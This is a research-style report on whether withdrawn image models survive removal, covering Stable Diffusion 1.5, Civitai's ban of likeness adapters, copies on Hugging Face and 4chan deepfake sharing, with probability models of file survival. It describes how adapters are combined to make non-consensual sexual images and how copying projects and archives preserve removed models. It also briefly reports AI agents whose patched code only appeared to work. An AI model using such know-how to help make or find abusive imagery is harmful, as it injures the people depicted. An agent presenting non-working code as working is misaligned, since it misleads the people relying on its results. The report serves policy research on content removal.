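Even if a host had found and deleted every mirror, most of the problem would have remained, because so many people had built other models from 1.5. These fine-tuned checkpoints run without the original, and adapters made for 1.5 often work with them.

Many models have been derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, though nobody has an exact count. When Runway withdrew the original, IEEE Spectrum found hundreds of them on Civitai alone. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for Refiners' *Stable Diffusion 1.5*, a repackaged part of the model, showed a family tree with 2,755 adapters. That tree is rough evidence because it depends on what uploaders declare about their files and counts the Refiners part as an adapter, which it is not in the usual sense. It also omits files on other sites and on private disks.

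For child abuse images, the derivatives of 1.5 matter more than the original model. Thorn's November 2024 case study reports that models based on 1.5 and trained further on sexual pictures of adults "continue to be the most popular mechanism" in dark-web communities of offenders. Some offenders also train adapters on real abuse images. The study shows that offenders had mostly moved on from the file that Runway deleted to altered versions, but it can't show that the removal failed, because some of its evidence may predate the removal. The altered versions depended on Runway's page only for the description that Diffusers looked up.

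Derivatives also help keep the original available, because they give more people a legitimate reason to save it. Somebody with an adapter for 1.5, or a research result that used it, needs the old checkpoint to run their own work. Most of these people have nothing to do with abuse, and they put up mirrors and answer questions on forums.

Earlier versions of the model also remained available. Version 1.5 was derived from version 1.2, and its developers had already published version 1.4. A determined effort to remove 1.5 would have to cover these earlier versions and the thousands of models derived from 1.5.

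### How hard anyone tried

Runway stopped offering the model, but there is no sign that it asked anyone else to do the same. It probably could not have forced them to under the licence. Thiel had addressed his recommendation to the platforms, but neither of the two largest acted on it.

Hugging Face told the researchers that it did not tolerate child abuse material and encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. It did not directly explain why it had hosted 1.5, and it made clear that the decision to remove the model was not its own. Copies then appeared on Hugging Face's site. The company could have quickly deleted those that were identical to the original, and one of its developers helped users keep their software running. Civitai continued to offer both 1.5 and models derived from it. Its spokesperson said that the company did not know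 what 1.5's developers had trained it on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

Hugging Face had acted faster in 2022, when the complaint was about ownership. After only an informal request from Stability AI, it put a public warning on the model and raised the possibility of disabling it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Stability AI claimed to own the file and hosts have established procedures for such claims. Still, it shows that Hugging Face was able to intervene.

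The case is therefore weak evidence about whether suppression works. It shows that copies outlast a publisher's departure, which hardly anyone doubted, and suggests that a departure alone does little to make a popular model harder to find. Hugging Face and Civitai never tested whether they could together have pushed 1.5 into the "darkest corners". Nobody has measured how many abusive pictures people made with 1.5 before and after August 2024, so the recall's effectiveness can't be calculated. Runway's removal also came 22 months after publication, which limited how much it could have prevented.

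### The Stable Diffusion 2 removals

A year later Stability AI's own models began to disappear as well. The official page of *stable-diffusion-2-1* was still up on 24 September 2025, but by 14 November users were reporting that this and other version 2 pages on Hugging Face returned errors. The November date comes from a probably machine-written reply in a forum thread, *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, but the effects are well documented. The person who started that thread had a readable model file but couldn't convert it because Diffusers tried to fetch a description from the missing page, the same fault as in 2024. xzhang14 reported in *Repository Not Found for url* that an exercise in an online AI course had also failed, and the staff fixed it by adding a local copy of the model.

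The reason for the removal is much less certain. *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, a web note labelled as AI-generated, says Stability AI removed the model to tidy up its range and prepare for the European Union's AI Act. The note paraphrases a company statement without quoting it. The explanation is plausible, but a source of this kind can't establish it.

Abuse is an unlikely motive, since the version 2 models were developed more cautiously. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue entry still online in March 2026, describes how Stability AI filtered the training pictures for 2.1 by a score for how likely each was to be unsafe, first with a strict limit of 0.1 and then with a looser one of 0.98. LAION found in 2024 that the overwhelming majority of the known abuse images scored above 0.99. If both used the same score, as the names suggest, even the looser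 limit would have kept most of those images out.

The version 2 models survived, like 1.5, and mirrors soon appeared. But version 2 had fewer devoted users, and some of them had more trouble getting it back. In a forum thread called *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one person asked for the old model, was directed to mirrors, and then asked whether these had to run on one's own computer. Nobody knew of an online version, and the person gave up. Another was willing to pay for hosting but didn't know how to arrange it. Eventually a forum regular built a working online version but warned that it was too slow to be useful without a graphics processor, which users would have to rent or own. Mirrors had been available throughout, but these two people regained access only when someone else agreed to run the model.

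## What happened to the models of real people that Civitai removed?

At the start of 2025, Civitai offered about 34,000 models of real people for download, and in May it banned them all. Unlike Runway, which had withdrawn a single checkpoint that it had published itself, Civitai was deleting many small files that other people had made and often wanted to keep online. Most were adapters, and the checkpoints they ran on remained available.

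### The stock before the ban

Two research teams counted these models in the months before the ban, using the records that Civitai publishes about everything it hosts.

For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected the records of 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters, a total of 231,252 models, that were on Civitai on 19 January 2025. Civitai's records flag a model as a "person of interest" if it imitates an identifiable individual, and 33,804 of the adapters (15.3 per cent) had this flag.

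The researchers then tried to identify the people. Uploaders often spelled names oddly to get past moderation, so the researchers first restored the normal spellings. They then used language software to pick out personal names and a large language model to infer each person's likely profession and country. After they excluded fictional characters and unclear cases, 16,078 names remained, or about two adapters per name. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. Wagner and Cetinic warn that the language model may have misidentified some people.

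Hawkins and colleagues collected every Civitai model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, after checking that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. The 34,439 models had 14,908,183 downloads in total. Some of the people depicted were not widely known. Over 1,000 models had tags connecting their subjects with Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

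The two totals differ by only 2 per cent, but this is limited evidence that they are accurate, because both teams used the same site's records from about the same time and counted only models that somebody had labelled. Models of private people are probably the most under-counted, because an uploader has little reason to tag a classmate or a former partner as a celebrity. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, writes that 404 Media had found models of "completely random, private people" on the site.

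Models in the sample that Hawkins and colleagues studied had about 430 downloads on average, but the 100 most popular averaged about 14,300 and accounted for nearly a tenth of the total. Of these 100 models, 97 depicted women. Because thousands of people had already saved a popular model, it was almost certain to survive its removal from Civitai. An obscure model might have had only a few dozen downloads, and its survival could depend on whether its maker kept the file.

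Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders, half of whom had shared only one model, while a single user had shared 975. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model that people could easily adapt. In December, uploaders added almost 2,400 models.

All this was within Civitai's rules. The site prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people, but it allowed models of them as long as the sample pictures were innocent. It also hosted adapters for particular sex acts. A user could download an adapter for a person and another for a sex act, apply both to the same checkpoint and post the results elsewhere. Maiberg had watched people do this in online groups since 2023, and describes them explaining to each other how easy it was.

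### Why Civitai banned the models

Civitai earned money from memberships and from "Buzz", a currency that users spend to generate images. In the spring of 2025, its payment processor objected to some of the site's content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first responded by banning several kinds of sexual content, stopping uploaders from earning money with content showing real people, and making that content harder to find.

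The processor cut Civitai off anyway. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, card payments were due to stop on Friday 23 May. Maiberg reports that Civitai announced the same day that it was removing all models and images of real people. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week.

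The announcement also blamed new laws, naming the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had recently signed. The American law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026). It also requires websites to remove such images after a complaint, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply with that part, according to a briefing by the law firm Skadden, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025). The duty covers pictures, not the adapters used to make them. As of June 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a ban in force on distributing such tools, though Britain had passed one.

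So Civitai had to delete tens of thousands of adapters within a week in May 2025 because of the payment deadline, not the Take It Down Act. The new laws may well have contributed by making payment companies more nervous about the site, and Civitai was probably also planning ahead for them. But the deletion was still a commercial decision, and a company that finds a more tolerant payment processor could decide to host such adapters.

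Civitai gave the uploaders "a short period of time" to access their own models. Everyone else seems to have lost access almost at once. By the time Maiberg's article came out on 27 May, four days after the announcement, his searches of the site no longer found the models. Removing them quickly was sensible if the aim was to stop new downloads, because it left people little time to collect files they did not already have. But the uploaders could use their extra time to save their models and post them on another site.

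### The copying

Civitai had been open with its users about the payment dispute, and when the first restrictions came in, before the ban, some of them began organising on Discord to copy everything on the site. By 27 May their server had over 100 members. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that two months later it had hundreds, who were still finding and reuploading deleted models, some with software that handled whole batches.

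Civitai's dispute gave volunteers a few weeks to prepare and a reason to save models they didn't want to use themselves. DeepNude's users had no such warning, and most users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned that Runway had removed it when their software stopped working. Copies of those two models had to come from people who happened to have the files.

Even so, the copying was incomplete. Maiberg quotes a project member as saying there "are many thousands such models which cannot be backed up", because Civitai had blocked access sooner than the group expected. In a Telegram channel for making sexual images of people without consent, some users urged others to grab as many models as they could, but were told that the models were already gone. One prolific maker of such images complained of being really affected by the removal.

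These remarks are from the first few days, and the project went on collecting for months. A model the volunteers had missed could still turn up later from its maker or an earlier downloader. But the remarks are the best evidence from any of the three withdrawals that a removal made some files unavailable to people who were trying to get them.

Maiberg expected the relief to be short, since uploaders could move to other sites, some of which were already competing for Civitai's users. He also thought the ban would be hard to enforce on Civitai itself, because a moderator or an automated filter can recognise a film star's name or face but cannot tell that an unfamiliar face in a sample picture belongs to a real person. The ban was therefore likely to protect private individuals least, and they also have the least help in getting such models removed.

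### Why the number of deletions is higher than the number of models counted

In July 2025, 404 Media reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and attributed the number to Wagner and Cetinic's research. That is about 16,000 more than the 33,804 adapters in their paper.

Part of the gap exists because the paper's data end on 19 January, four months before the ban, and people went on uploading. If they kept adding models at the December rate that Hawkins and colleagues recorded, almost 2,400 a month, the total would have reached about 43,000 by late May. To reach 50,000, uploads would have had to average around 4,000 a month, which is possible given how fast they had been growing.

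The two numbers also cover different things. The 33,804 are adapters with a particular flag, while the deletions may include checkpoints and adapters that nobody had flagged before Civitai's staff searched for them. 404 Media does not break its figure down or explain how it relates to the 33,804. "Tens of thousands" is a safe description of the number deleted, and 50,000 is a reasonable estimate from people who had the list of deletions.

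### The copies on Hugging Face

Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models. The reporter matched its entries with files available elsewhere and found that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the models.

This is the firmest evidence that models from Civitai survived the ban, because it matches particular deleted files to particular copies. Nobody has published such a comparison for DeepNude. The copies the reporter matched amount to about a tenth of the deletions, but this is a minimum, because he looked at only one host and 404 Media does not say whether he checked the whole list. The other nine-tenths may have been on other sites or private disks, or may not have survived.

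The uploaders had disguised the copies, so people browsing Hugging Face would not have recognised them as models of real people. The disguise protected the files from moderators, but it also hid them from anyone who did not already know where to look. On Civitai, by contrast, a visitor could browse likeness models by tag and see sample pictures.

Before the ban, Hugging Face hosted relatively few of these models. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues searched both sites for reasonably popular models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They found just under 200 likeness models on Hugging Face and nearly 1,900 on Civitai. Their method would have missed disguised files, so the rise from 200 to 5,000 on Hugging Face is partly due to better information. But all 5,000 had been on Civitai's deletion list, and 404 Media traced their arrival to the copying project.

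It is not entirely clear whether the files broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover nearly every likeness model. Some months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people, and pointed out that such models can have legitimate uses. Two of the copies it found were of Vladimir Putin, for example, and could be used for satire. But the vast majority were of famous women, and no one disputes that the policy prohibits sexual content made without consent. That rule is hard for moderators to apply to an adapter, which can be well suited to making such content without containing any.

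Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. The models were still up more than a week after its article, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Transformer had found dozens of models on the site with file names that openly labeled them as being for pornographic images of celebrities. One model, for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance, had been there for almost five months, so it must have been uploaded well before Civitai's ban. The ban therefore cannot account for all such models on Hugging Face.

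A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found. Transformer sent a list of links. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of the models on the list. It had not banned the accounts that uploaded them, and a brief further search found many more models from the same accounts.

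Hugging Face could have gone much further with little effort. 404 Media's spreadsheet included the hash of each deleted file, and with that list the company could have found every unchanged copy on its servers, whatever name the uploader had given it. Transformer also reports that just a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection. On Civitai, thousands of people had supplied these models, so banning any one of them would have achieved little. The copying project had gathered the models into a few hands, and for a while Hugging Face had an unusually good opportunity to remove a large part of them at once. (The uploaders could have come back with new accounts and slightly altered files, but they would have had to do the work again.)

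Nearly a year later, the company's response had changed little. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The file names showed that the adapters were meant for a checkpoint used mainly for pornography. None had an age check. Other users offered similar adapters of well-known entertainers, including some who had become famous as teenagers.

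The earlier complaints had some effect. Most of the users from Transformer's 2025 investigation still appeared to have their accounts, but some or all of their models were gone, including the one of the actress. Transformer does not say how many of the 5,000 copies from Civitai remained, or whether the adapters of politicians had ever been on Civitai. Its 2026 article shows that Hugging Face was still hosting models of this kind, but not what had happened to the particular files that Civitai deleted.

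### What people were sharing on 4chan in 2026

More recent evidence comes from a forum where people make and swap the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, by three researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, covers 41 days on one board of 4chan, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Some users there post a photograph and ask for a sexual version of it, and others make it for them.

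The researchers collected 3,661 discussion threads with 80,366 posts and 49,874 pictures and videos. They used one program to pick out the sexual pictures and a second to find those that AI had generated. The second program tended to miss photographs in which only the clothes had been altered, so they trained a third to recognise these. They ended up with 15,902 images. They added all 8,203 videos, because nearly all of the 200 they sampled were AI-generated sexual content. The total was 24,105 items from a single board in under six weeks.

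To find out where the makers got their models, the researchers gathered the links posted in the threads and in guides the threads referred to. They found 4,216 working links to models. Publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and 864 of those were likeness adapters. Almost all of the likeness adapters were of famous women, 492 people in total.

Nearly all the sexual models, 98.7 per cent, came through one public archive, which keeps models that other hosts have removed. The researchers do not name it, so as not to send people there. Almost every model on it had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63.0 per cent had been deleted from the original host at least once but could still be downloaded. (This is a share of the models that survived, and says nothing about how many did not.)

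The 63 per cent amounts to about 900 models, including adapters for sex acts and body types as well as likeness models. The study does not date the deletions, so some may have had nothing to do with Civitai's ban. When 404 Media reported in 2025 that it had found copies on a server, nobody knew whether anyone was using them, but the study found that people on 4chan who were making abusive images were sharing working links to deleted models.

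The researchers conclude that removing models after publication is difficult, and that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models from being published at all. Their evidence supports the first conclusion, and the second is sound advice for hosts, but their figures also suggest another place to intervene. If almost every link leads through one archive, closing it would break nearly all of them at once, even though the files would still exist. The study doesn't report anyone trying this. A replacement might appear within days, or it might take months to rebuild the collection and let people know where to find it.

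### The checkpoints behind the images

The researchers also tried to identify which models had made the images, using a commercial detector that estimates the most likely one. They applied it only to wholly synthetic scenes, because its estimates are unreliable for real photographs with the clothes replaced.

The Stable Diffusion family accounted for the largest share of these images, which the paper gives as 42.4 per cent in its body and 42.7 per cent in its abstract. Flux followed with 15.3 per cent. A model called Wan accounted for 66.5 per cent of the videos. All of these models are open-weight, so people can run them without a filter.

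Most of the Stable Diffusion figure seems to come from SDXL, a larger and newer model than version 1.5. According to the study, SDXL made 36.4 per cent of the celebrity images and 18.2 per cent of the others. If the synthetic scenes were split between celebrities and other people roughly as all the images were, SDXL made a little over a quarter of them. That leaves about 15 per cent for all other versions of Stable Diffusion combined, including 1.5 and the many checkpoints that people have built from it. This is a rough calculation based on an automated guess, but it suggests that by 2026 the checkpoint Runway had withdrawn was no longer the main tool on this board, and that people had moved to SDXL, which had not been withdrawn.

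SDXL's larger share of the celebrity images is probably due to the supply of likeness adapters. SDXL was the most common base for the models that people shared on the board, at 35.9 per cent, ahead of Flux at 29.5 per cent. Someone who wants pictures of a famous actress can download a ready-made SDXL adapter from the archive, which is unlikely to have one for a neighbour.

But people who are not celebrities are now the more common targets. The study classed 55.8 per cent of the items as showing them, and about three-quarters of the requests concerned them. (The program that sorted the pictures agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time in a test on 100 images, so the 55.8 per cent figure could be off by several points.) Newer tools can alter or animate a single photograph, whereas a likeness adapter takes about 20. Whether Civitai's models survived makes no difference to the victims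 of these newer tools, because making the images did not require one.

### The people who make the images

Most people on the board asked someone else to make pictures or videos for them rather than downloading models themselves. The researchers counted 16,876 requests and matched 22.6 per cent of them with a picture or video of the same person in the same thread. The true share of requests fulfilled is probably higher, because the matching relied on recognising faces and failed when a face was unclear.

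The study identifies a small group of 61 users who posted under a name and shared at least five items each. Together they posted 4,981 items, or 20.7 per cent of everything the researchers found. The most active user posted 780, and the top ten posted about two-thirds of the group's total. The real concentration could be greater, because 91 per cent of all posts on the board were anonymous, and some of the anonymous images may have come from these same users or from others who posted as much.

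The people who made the pictures also started the five threads with the most requests, and requests surged whenever the most active of them opened a new thread. Several set rules about whom they would accept, and some wanted to know the woman's name and how the requester knew her. Seventeen gave advice on hardware, writing prompts and training adapters, which helped others start making images themselves. Some appeared to make pictures for recognition, while others used their free work to advertise paid commissions on private channels.

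The Telegram bot that followed DeepNude worked similarly, with one operator running the software for many users. 4chan has more operators, who take requests by hand. In both cases, far more people get images made with a surviving model than ever download it. If a removal stopped every casual user from finding a model but left 61 operators like these with copies, people could still request images from them.

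## How complete is this record, and what may have disappeared?

People know about the withdrawals of DeepNude, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Civitai's likeness models partly because copies survived. Reporters are more likely to write about a banned model they find still circulating than about a deleted one they can't find. Researchers can only collect files and links that still work. A list of withdrawn models compiled from these sources would therefore consist mostly of survivors, even if most withdrawn models had vanished.

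Some removals leave hardly any trace. Hawkins and colleagues mention an update in which Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and removing about five to ten models a month. Nobody seems to have published what happened to the removed models. They may be circulating in private, or Civitai may have deleted the only public copies, and neither outcome would have made the news.

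None of this casts doubt on the documented cases of survival, but showing that withdrawn models generally survive would require a count of all withdrawn models, including those that nobody can find any more. Two published figures appear to rest on such a count.

### The 10 per cent and the 63 per cent

404 Media counted over 5,000 copies on Hugging Face of models that Civitai had deleted. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so about 10 per cent survived there. The share that survived anywhere was probably higher, but 10 per cent is not a strict minimum, because Civitai may have deleted more than 50,000. If it had deleted 80,000, the same 5,000 copies would be about 6 per cent. The count also dates from July 2025, when volunteers were still uploading copies.

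*From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that 63.0 per cent of archived models on 4chan had been deleted at least once by their original host. This figure can't show what share of models survived, because the sample included only links that still worked and so left out any model that had vanished.

The researchers found about 900 deleted models that people could still download and about 530 models that no host had deleted. If another 100 deleted models had disappeared completely, the survival rate for deleted models would be 90 per cent (900 of 1,000). If 8,100 had disappeared, it would be 10 per cent. The researchers would have reported 63.0 per cent in both cases.

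The figure is also high because the links led to an archive of removed models. A count of the dead links in the same threads would have been better evidence of loss, but the paper does not give one.

### A simple model of survival

Nobody has measured the survival rate, but basic probability shows which models are likely to survive. Suppose *N* people hold a copy of a model when its host removes it, and each independently keeps the file and shares it again with probability *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one copy comes back into circulation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

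| People holding a copy | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 433 | 4% | 35% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These values of *p* are guesses, and the table shows how much depends on them. When *p* is small, what matters is *pN*, the number of people who can be expected to keep and re-share the file. If that number is 0.1, the model will probably disappear. If it is 5, the chance of losing the model is under 1 per cent. (The 63 per cent in the table is what the formula gives whenever *pN* is 1. Its resemblance to the 4chan figure is a coincidence.)

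The table includes 433 because the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai were downloaded an average of 433 times. If *p* is 0.001, a model with 433 holders has a 35 per cent chance of surviving.

Using the average number of downloads overstates the obscure models' chances of survival. Suppose half of them had 50 downloads and the other half 816, which still averages 433. Their survival chances would be about 5 and 56 per cent, or 30 per cent overall instead of 35. The overestimate grows as downloads become more unequal, and downloads on Civitai were very unequal.

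Download counts can also overstate the number of holders, because the same person may fetch a file twice or take every new version of it. If each holder accounts for two downloads on average, *N* falls to about 216 and the chance of survival falls from 35 to 19 per cent. The counts can also be too low, because Civitai doesn't record people who get the file from a friend.

DeepNude and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were far beyond this uncertain range. DeepNude's makers claimed 95,464 active users, and even if each user had only a one-in-10,000 chance of keeping and sharing the program, it had a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had millions of downloads a month. Both were almost certain to survive by the time they were withdrawn, so their survival is very poor evidence about whether a model with 50 downloads would survive.

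Time online matters because the number of holders, *N*, grows with it. If a model gains 100 holders a day and *p* is 0.001, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of surviving removal after one day and a 63 per cent chance after ten. After 100 days, it is almost certain to survive. A very early withdrawal might therefore undo a release, leaving only a dead link that nobody remembers.

However, the first hundred people to download a model are probably more enthusiastic than the next thousand. One of them was the commenter who started downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 while Runway and Stability AI were still arguing over whether it should be online. If *p* is much higher among early downloaders, early withdrawals fail more often than the table suggests.

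### When holders do not act independently

The formula assumes that each holder decides alone, which is plainly false. Baker, Shah and colleagues warn in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that archive designers make the same mistake when they add copies of important data and assume the copies will fail independently. In practice, one event often destroys several. They cite a six-month log of every fault in a collection of 368 disk drives, where a single power cut accounted for 22 per cent of all machine restarts. One person's error can also destroy copies managed by the same administrator.

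Civitai's deleted models have the same weakness, because a few accounts uploaded much of the collection on Hugging Face and nearly all the links on 4chan led through one archive. Thousands of models may therefore survive for years and then become unavailable on the same day. Counting each model as a separate survival overstates how secure they are. It also overstates the evidence they provide, because one group's decision to copy everything may account for most of them.

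Archiving models regardless of popularity makes obscure ones much more likely to survive. Suppose archivists save a random fifth of everything on a site. The chance of losing a model is then 0.8 × (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of people holding a copy and *p* is the chance that any one of them preserves it. A model with ten holders has a 1 per cent chance of surviving without the archivists and a 21 per cent chance with them, so its survival depends almost entirely on whether somebody was collecting at the time.

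Copying a whole site's catalogue takes little time. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* reports that researchers copied 63,182 model packages from the site in two days in 2022, and only 186 of the copies failed. But the compressed copy was about 20 GB, or roughly 0.3 MB per package, which is far too small to include most models' weights. The researchers write that each package can be reconstructed with its weights. Presumably their copy holds references to the large files, so reconstruction works only as long as Hugging Face still has them. Preserving the models themselves takes far more storage, though adapters need much less than checkpoints.

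Advance notice raises *p*, the chance that a given holder keeps and shares a model, because it prompts people to save files they hadn't thought of keeping. If notice made *p* five times as high, the chance that a model with 433 holders survives would rise from 35 to 89 per cent. Civitai's users had notice, so their case is a poor guide to models removed without warning, which may be much less likely to survive.

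### Copies that nobody is offering

The best measurements of files dropping out of circulation are old and do not concern AI. *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues, 2009) followed 46,227 torrents published on one website over 38 days from December 2008. A torrent depends on seeders, users who have the whole file and stay connected so that others can download it. Within a month, 17,568 of the torrents (38 per cent) had lost all their seeders at some point.

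A seeder later returned to 64 per cent of the affected torrents, probably because the software rejoins old torrents by default when a user starts it. The gaps in availability lasted 43 hours on average, and the periods of availability between them averaged less than 13 hours. In a smaller sample that the team watched more closely, 14 per cent of the torrents without a seeder still worked because the downloaders together had every piece of the file. These torrents had an average of 281 downloaders online shortly before the last seeder left, compared with 112 for those that failed.

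Someone who checked one of these torrents at the wrong time would have concluded that the file was lost, when it was on a computer that was switched off. Among users stuck in a torrent that had become incomplete, 89 per cent gave up. Someone searching for withdrawn models can make the same mistake and count a file as gone when its holder is only offline. The percentages are unlikely to apply to withdrawn models, because the torrents were of all kinds and people who collect banned models may keep them available for longer.

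Little comparable evidence exists for models. According to *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), about half of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next. This measures popularity, not deletion, since a model can drop out of the top 1,000 and stay online. But it does suggest that the number of people who hold copies of a model usually grows quickly for only a short time, after which fewer people have a reason to preserve one.

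The most direct report of loss is still the Civitai volunteer's early remark that the project could not back up "many thousands" of the models, though the volunteer could not know whether other people had saved copies.

Most surviving copies are presumably on private disks, which are not very safe places to keep them. Baker and colleagues point out that stored data can decay without anyone noticing until they try to open the file. They cite studies in which CD-ROMs sold as lasting for decades often lasted only two to five years. A forgotten copy of DeepNude might be enough to bring the program back, but it is also at risk of decay because nobody checks or replaces it.

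### Files that survive but no longer work

A surviving file may also be useless to the person who finds it, because it contains malware, as some copies of DeepNude did, or for other reasons.

Some files have lost the information that identifies them. Baker and colleagues describe a large IT company that closed a research laboratory, copied its projects to tape and sent the tapes to another laboratory. When researchers there wanted some of the data, nobody could tell which tape it was on, and there was too much to search. A likeness adapter with an uninformative name and no sample pictures is similarly hard to identify once the people who know what it is have moved on. Names are unreliable even when nobody is hiding anything. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that only 6.64 per cent of the language models on the site have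 an explicitly stated version, and that developers often replace the weights without changing the version label. Two files with the same name may therefore be different models.

An adapter may also be paired with the wrong checkpoint, and may then do nothing sensible. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) describes an adapter listed for the language model Llama 3.1 but trained on Llama 3. On Llama 3.1 it visibly changed the answers, but the changes were meaningless. Another adapter altered the weights so little that it had no effect.

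In a random sample of 80 public adapters for language models, only six passed both checks, which tested whether an adapter matched the base model and whether it changed the model enough to matter. But about two-thirds of the adapters that loaded failed because they did not match the base model, and many of these may work on another one.

Checkpoints for image models are easy to get, so missing ones have not been much of an obstacle, but that could change. In the data that Wagner and Cetinic collected from Civitai in January 2025, at least 20 of the 30 most downloaded adapters were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If that checkpoint became scarce, these adapters would be of little use to people who did not already have it. Their popularity also gives people a reason to keep copies of the checkpoint.

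Old software causes more everyday trouble, because a model file can stay intact but stop running when the programs it depends on change. *From Release to Adoption* (2025), a study of the difficulties developers face when reusing published models, counts 118 problems with the software environment. In 42 of these, two components had incompatible versions, and in 27 a component was missing or no longer supported.

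But this kind of decay is becoming easy to repair. *Bolo* (Li, Petrovic and Park, 2026) tested 5,444 popular Hugging Face models that the site's standard software is supposed to support. Of these, 69.3 per cent ran with the code from the official instructions. Installing missing components raised this to 88 per cent, and AI agents that read the error messages and patched the code raised it to 97.3 per cent. Some of the patched programs only appeared to work, and excluding the suspicious ones lowered the figure to 95.6 per cent.

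Li and colleagues also tested the agents on 1,581 models that the standard software does not cover, so the agents had to write a program for each one from scratch. The agents' programs ran without errors for 86 per cent of the models, at a total cost of about $135, or less than 9 cents per model. The models did many different jobs, so the success rates may not hold for image generators, and a program that runs can still give bad results. Even so, obsolete software is probably less likely to make withdrawn models unusable than it was a few years ago.

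### How to measure the survival rate

A proper study would start from a list of models compiled before the removal, so that it includes the ones that vanished. Wagner and Cetinic's records of Civitai date from four months before the ban, and the 2022 copy of Hugging Face's catalogue could serve the same purpose for that site. Researchers would draw a random sample of, say, 1,000 models that the host later deleted, making sure it included enough obscure ones. If they could still find 10 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. A second sample of models that no host had deleted would show how many disappear anyway, because their makers lose interest or tidy up.

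The hosts should do most of the searching. They can compare the hashes of the sampled models with those of files on their own servers, so researchers would not have to obtain any abusive model, and they could publish the totals without revealing where any copy is. The hosts would also need to compare the weights to catch altered files. Repeating the search after six months, a year and two years would help distinguish models that are lost from those that are temporarily out of circulation.

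Searching outside the big hosts is harder, because failing to find a copy does not mean there isn't one. A method ecologists use to estimate fish populations offers a partial remedy. Two teams search independently. Suppose the first finds 300 models, the second finds 200, and 150 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's models, so it has presumably found half of all the models, which makes the total about 400. The independence problem arises here too, since both teams will tend to find the same easy-to-find copies, making the estimate too low.

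An experiment could test the effect of early withdrawal directly. Researchers could publish several hundred harmless adapters, such as ones for drawing styles, and withdraw each after a randomly chosen number of downloads, some with a week's notice and some with none. A year later they would look for copies. This would give the first real measurement of *p*, at least for harmless models. People who collect models of real women may be more likely to keep them than people who like a watercolour style, so researchers would have to compare the result with the figures for Civitai's deleted models before applying it to those models.

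## Did the takedowns reduce access and use, even though copies survived?

A takedown might have made the surviving copies much harder to get, or prevented much of the harm. Even a perfect count of those copies would not show how many people still find and use them.

### What Civitai's users lost

When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, its users lost a searchable catalogue, which the disguised copies on Hugging Face did not replace. They also lost the ability to generate images of real people on Civitai's servers without owning a graphics card. (This probably made little difference to abuse, because Civitai's rules had already pushed people who wanted sexual pictures to run the adapters somewhere else.)

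Maiberg's headline called the ban a "major blow", but he wrote more cautiously in the article that it would hamper the making of such images "at least temporarily". This was a well-informed reporter's forecast, made within days of the ban.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect. The team analysed the text of 282,154 posts from 4chan, on a different board from the one the CISPA researchers studied. In July 2025 one user wrote that since Civitai's ban people "had to make private new ones", and complained of finding no adapters for two famous women. Mentions of models, guides and other resources rose briefly in July and August, and the team suggests that sharing may have moved from Civitai to 4chan.

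The data start on 9 June, 17 days after the ban, so they don't cover the period before it. They also include only part of June, which accounts for some of the rise from June to July. The rest could come from people replacing what they had lost, or from ordinary variation.

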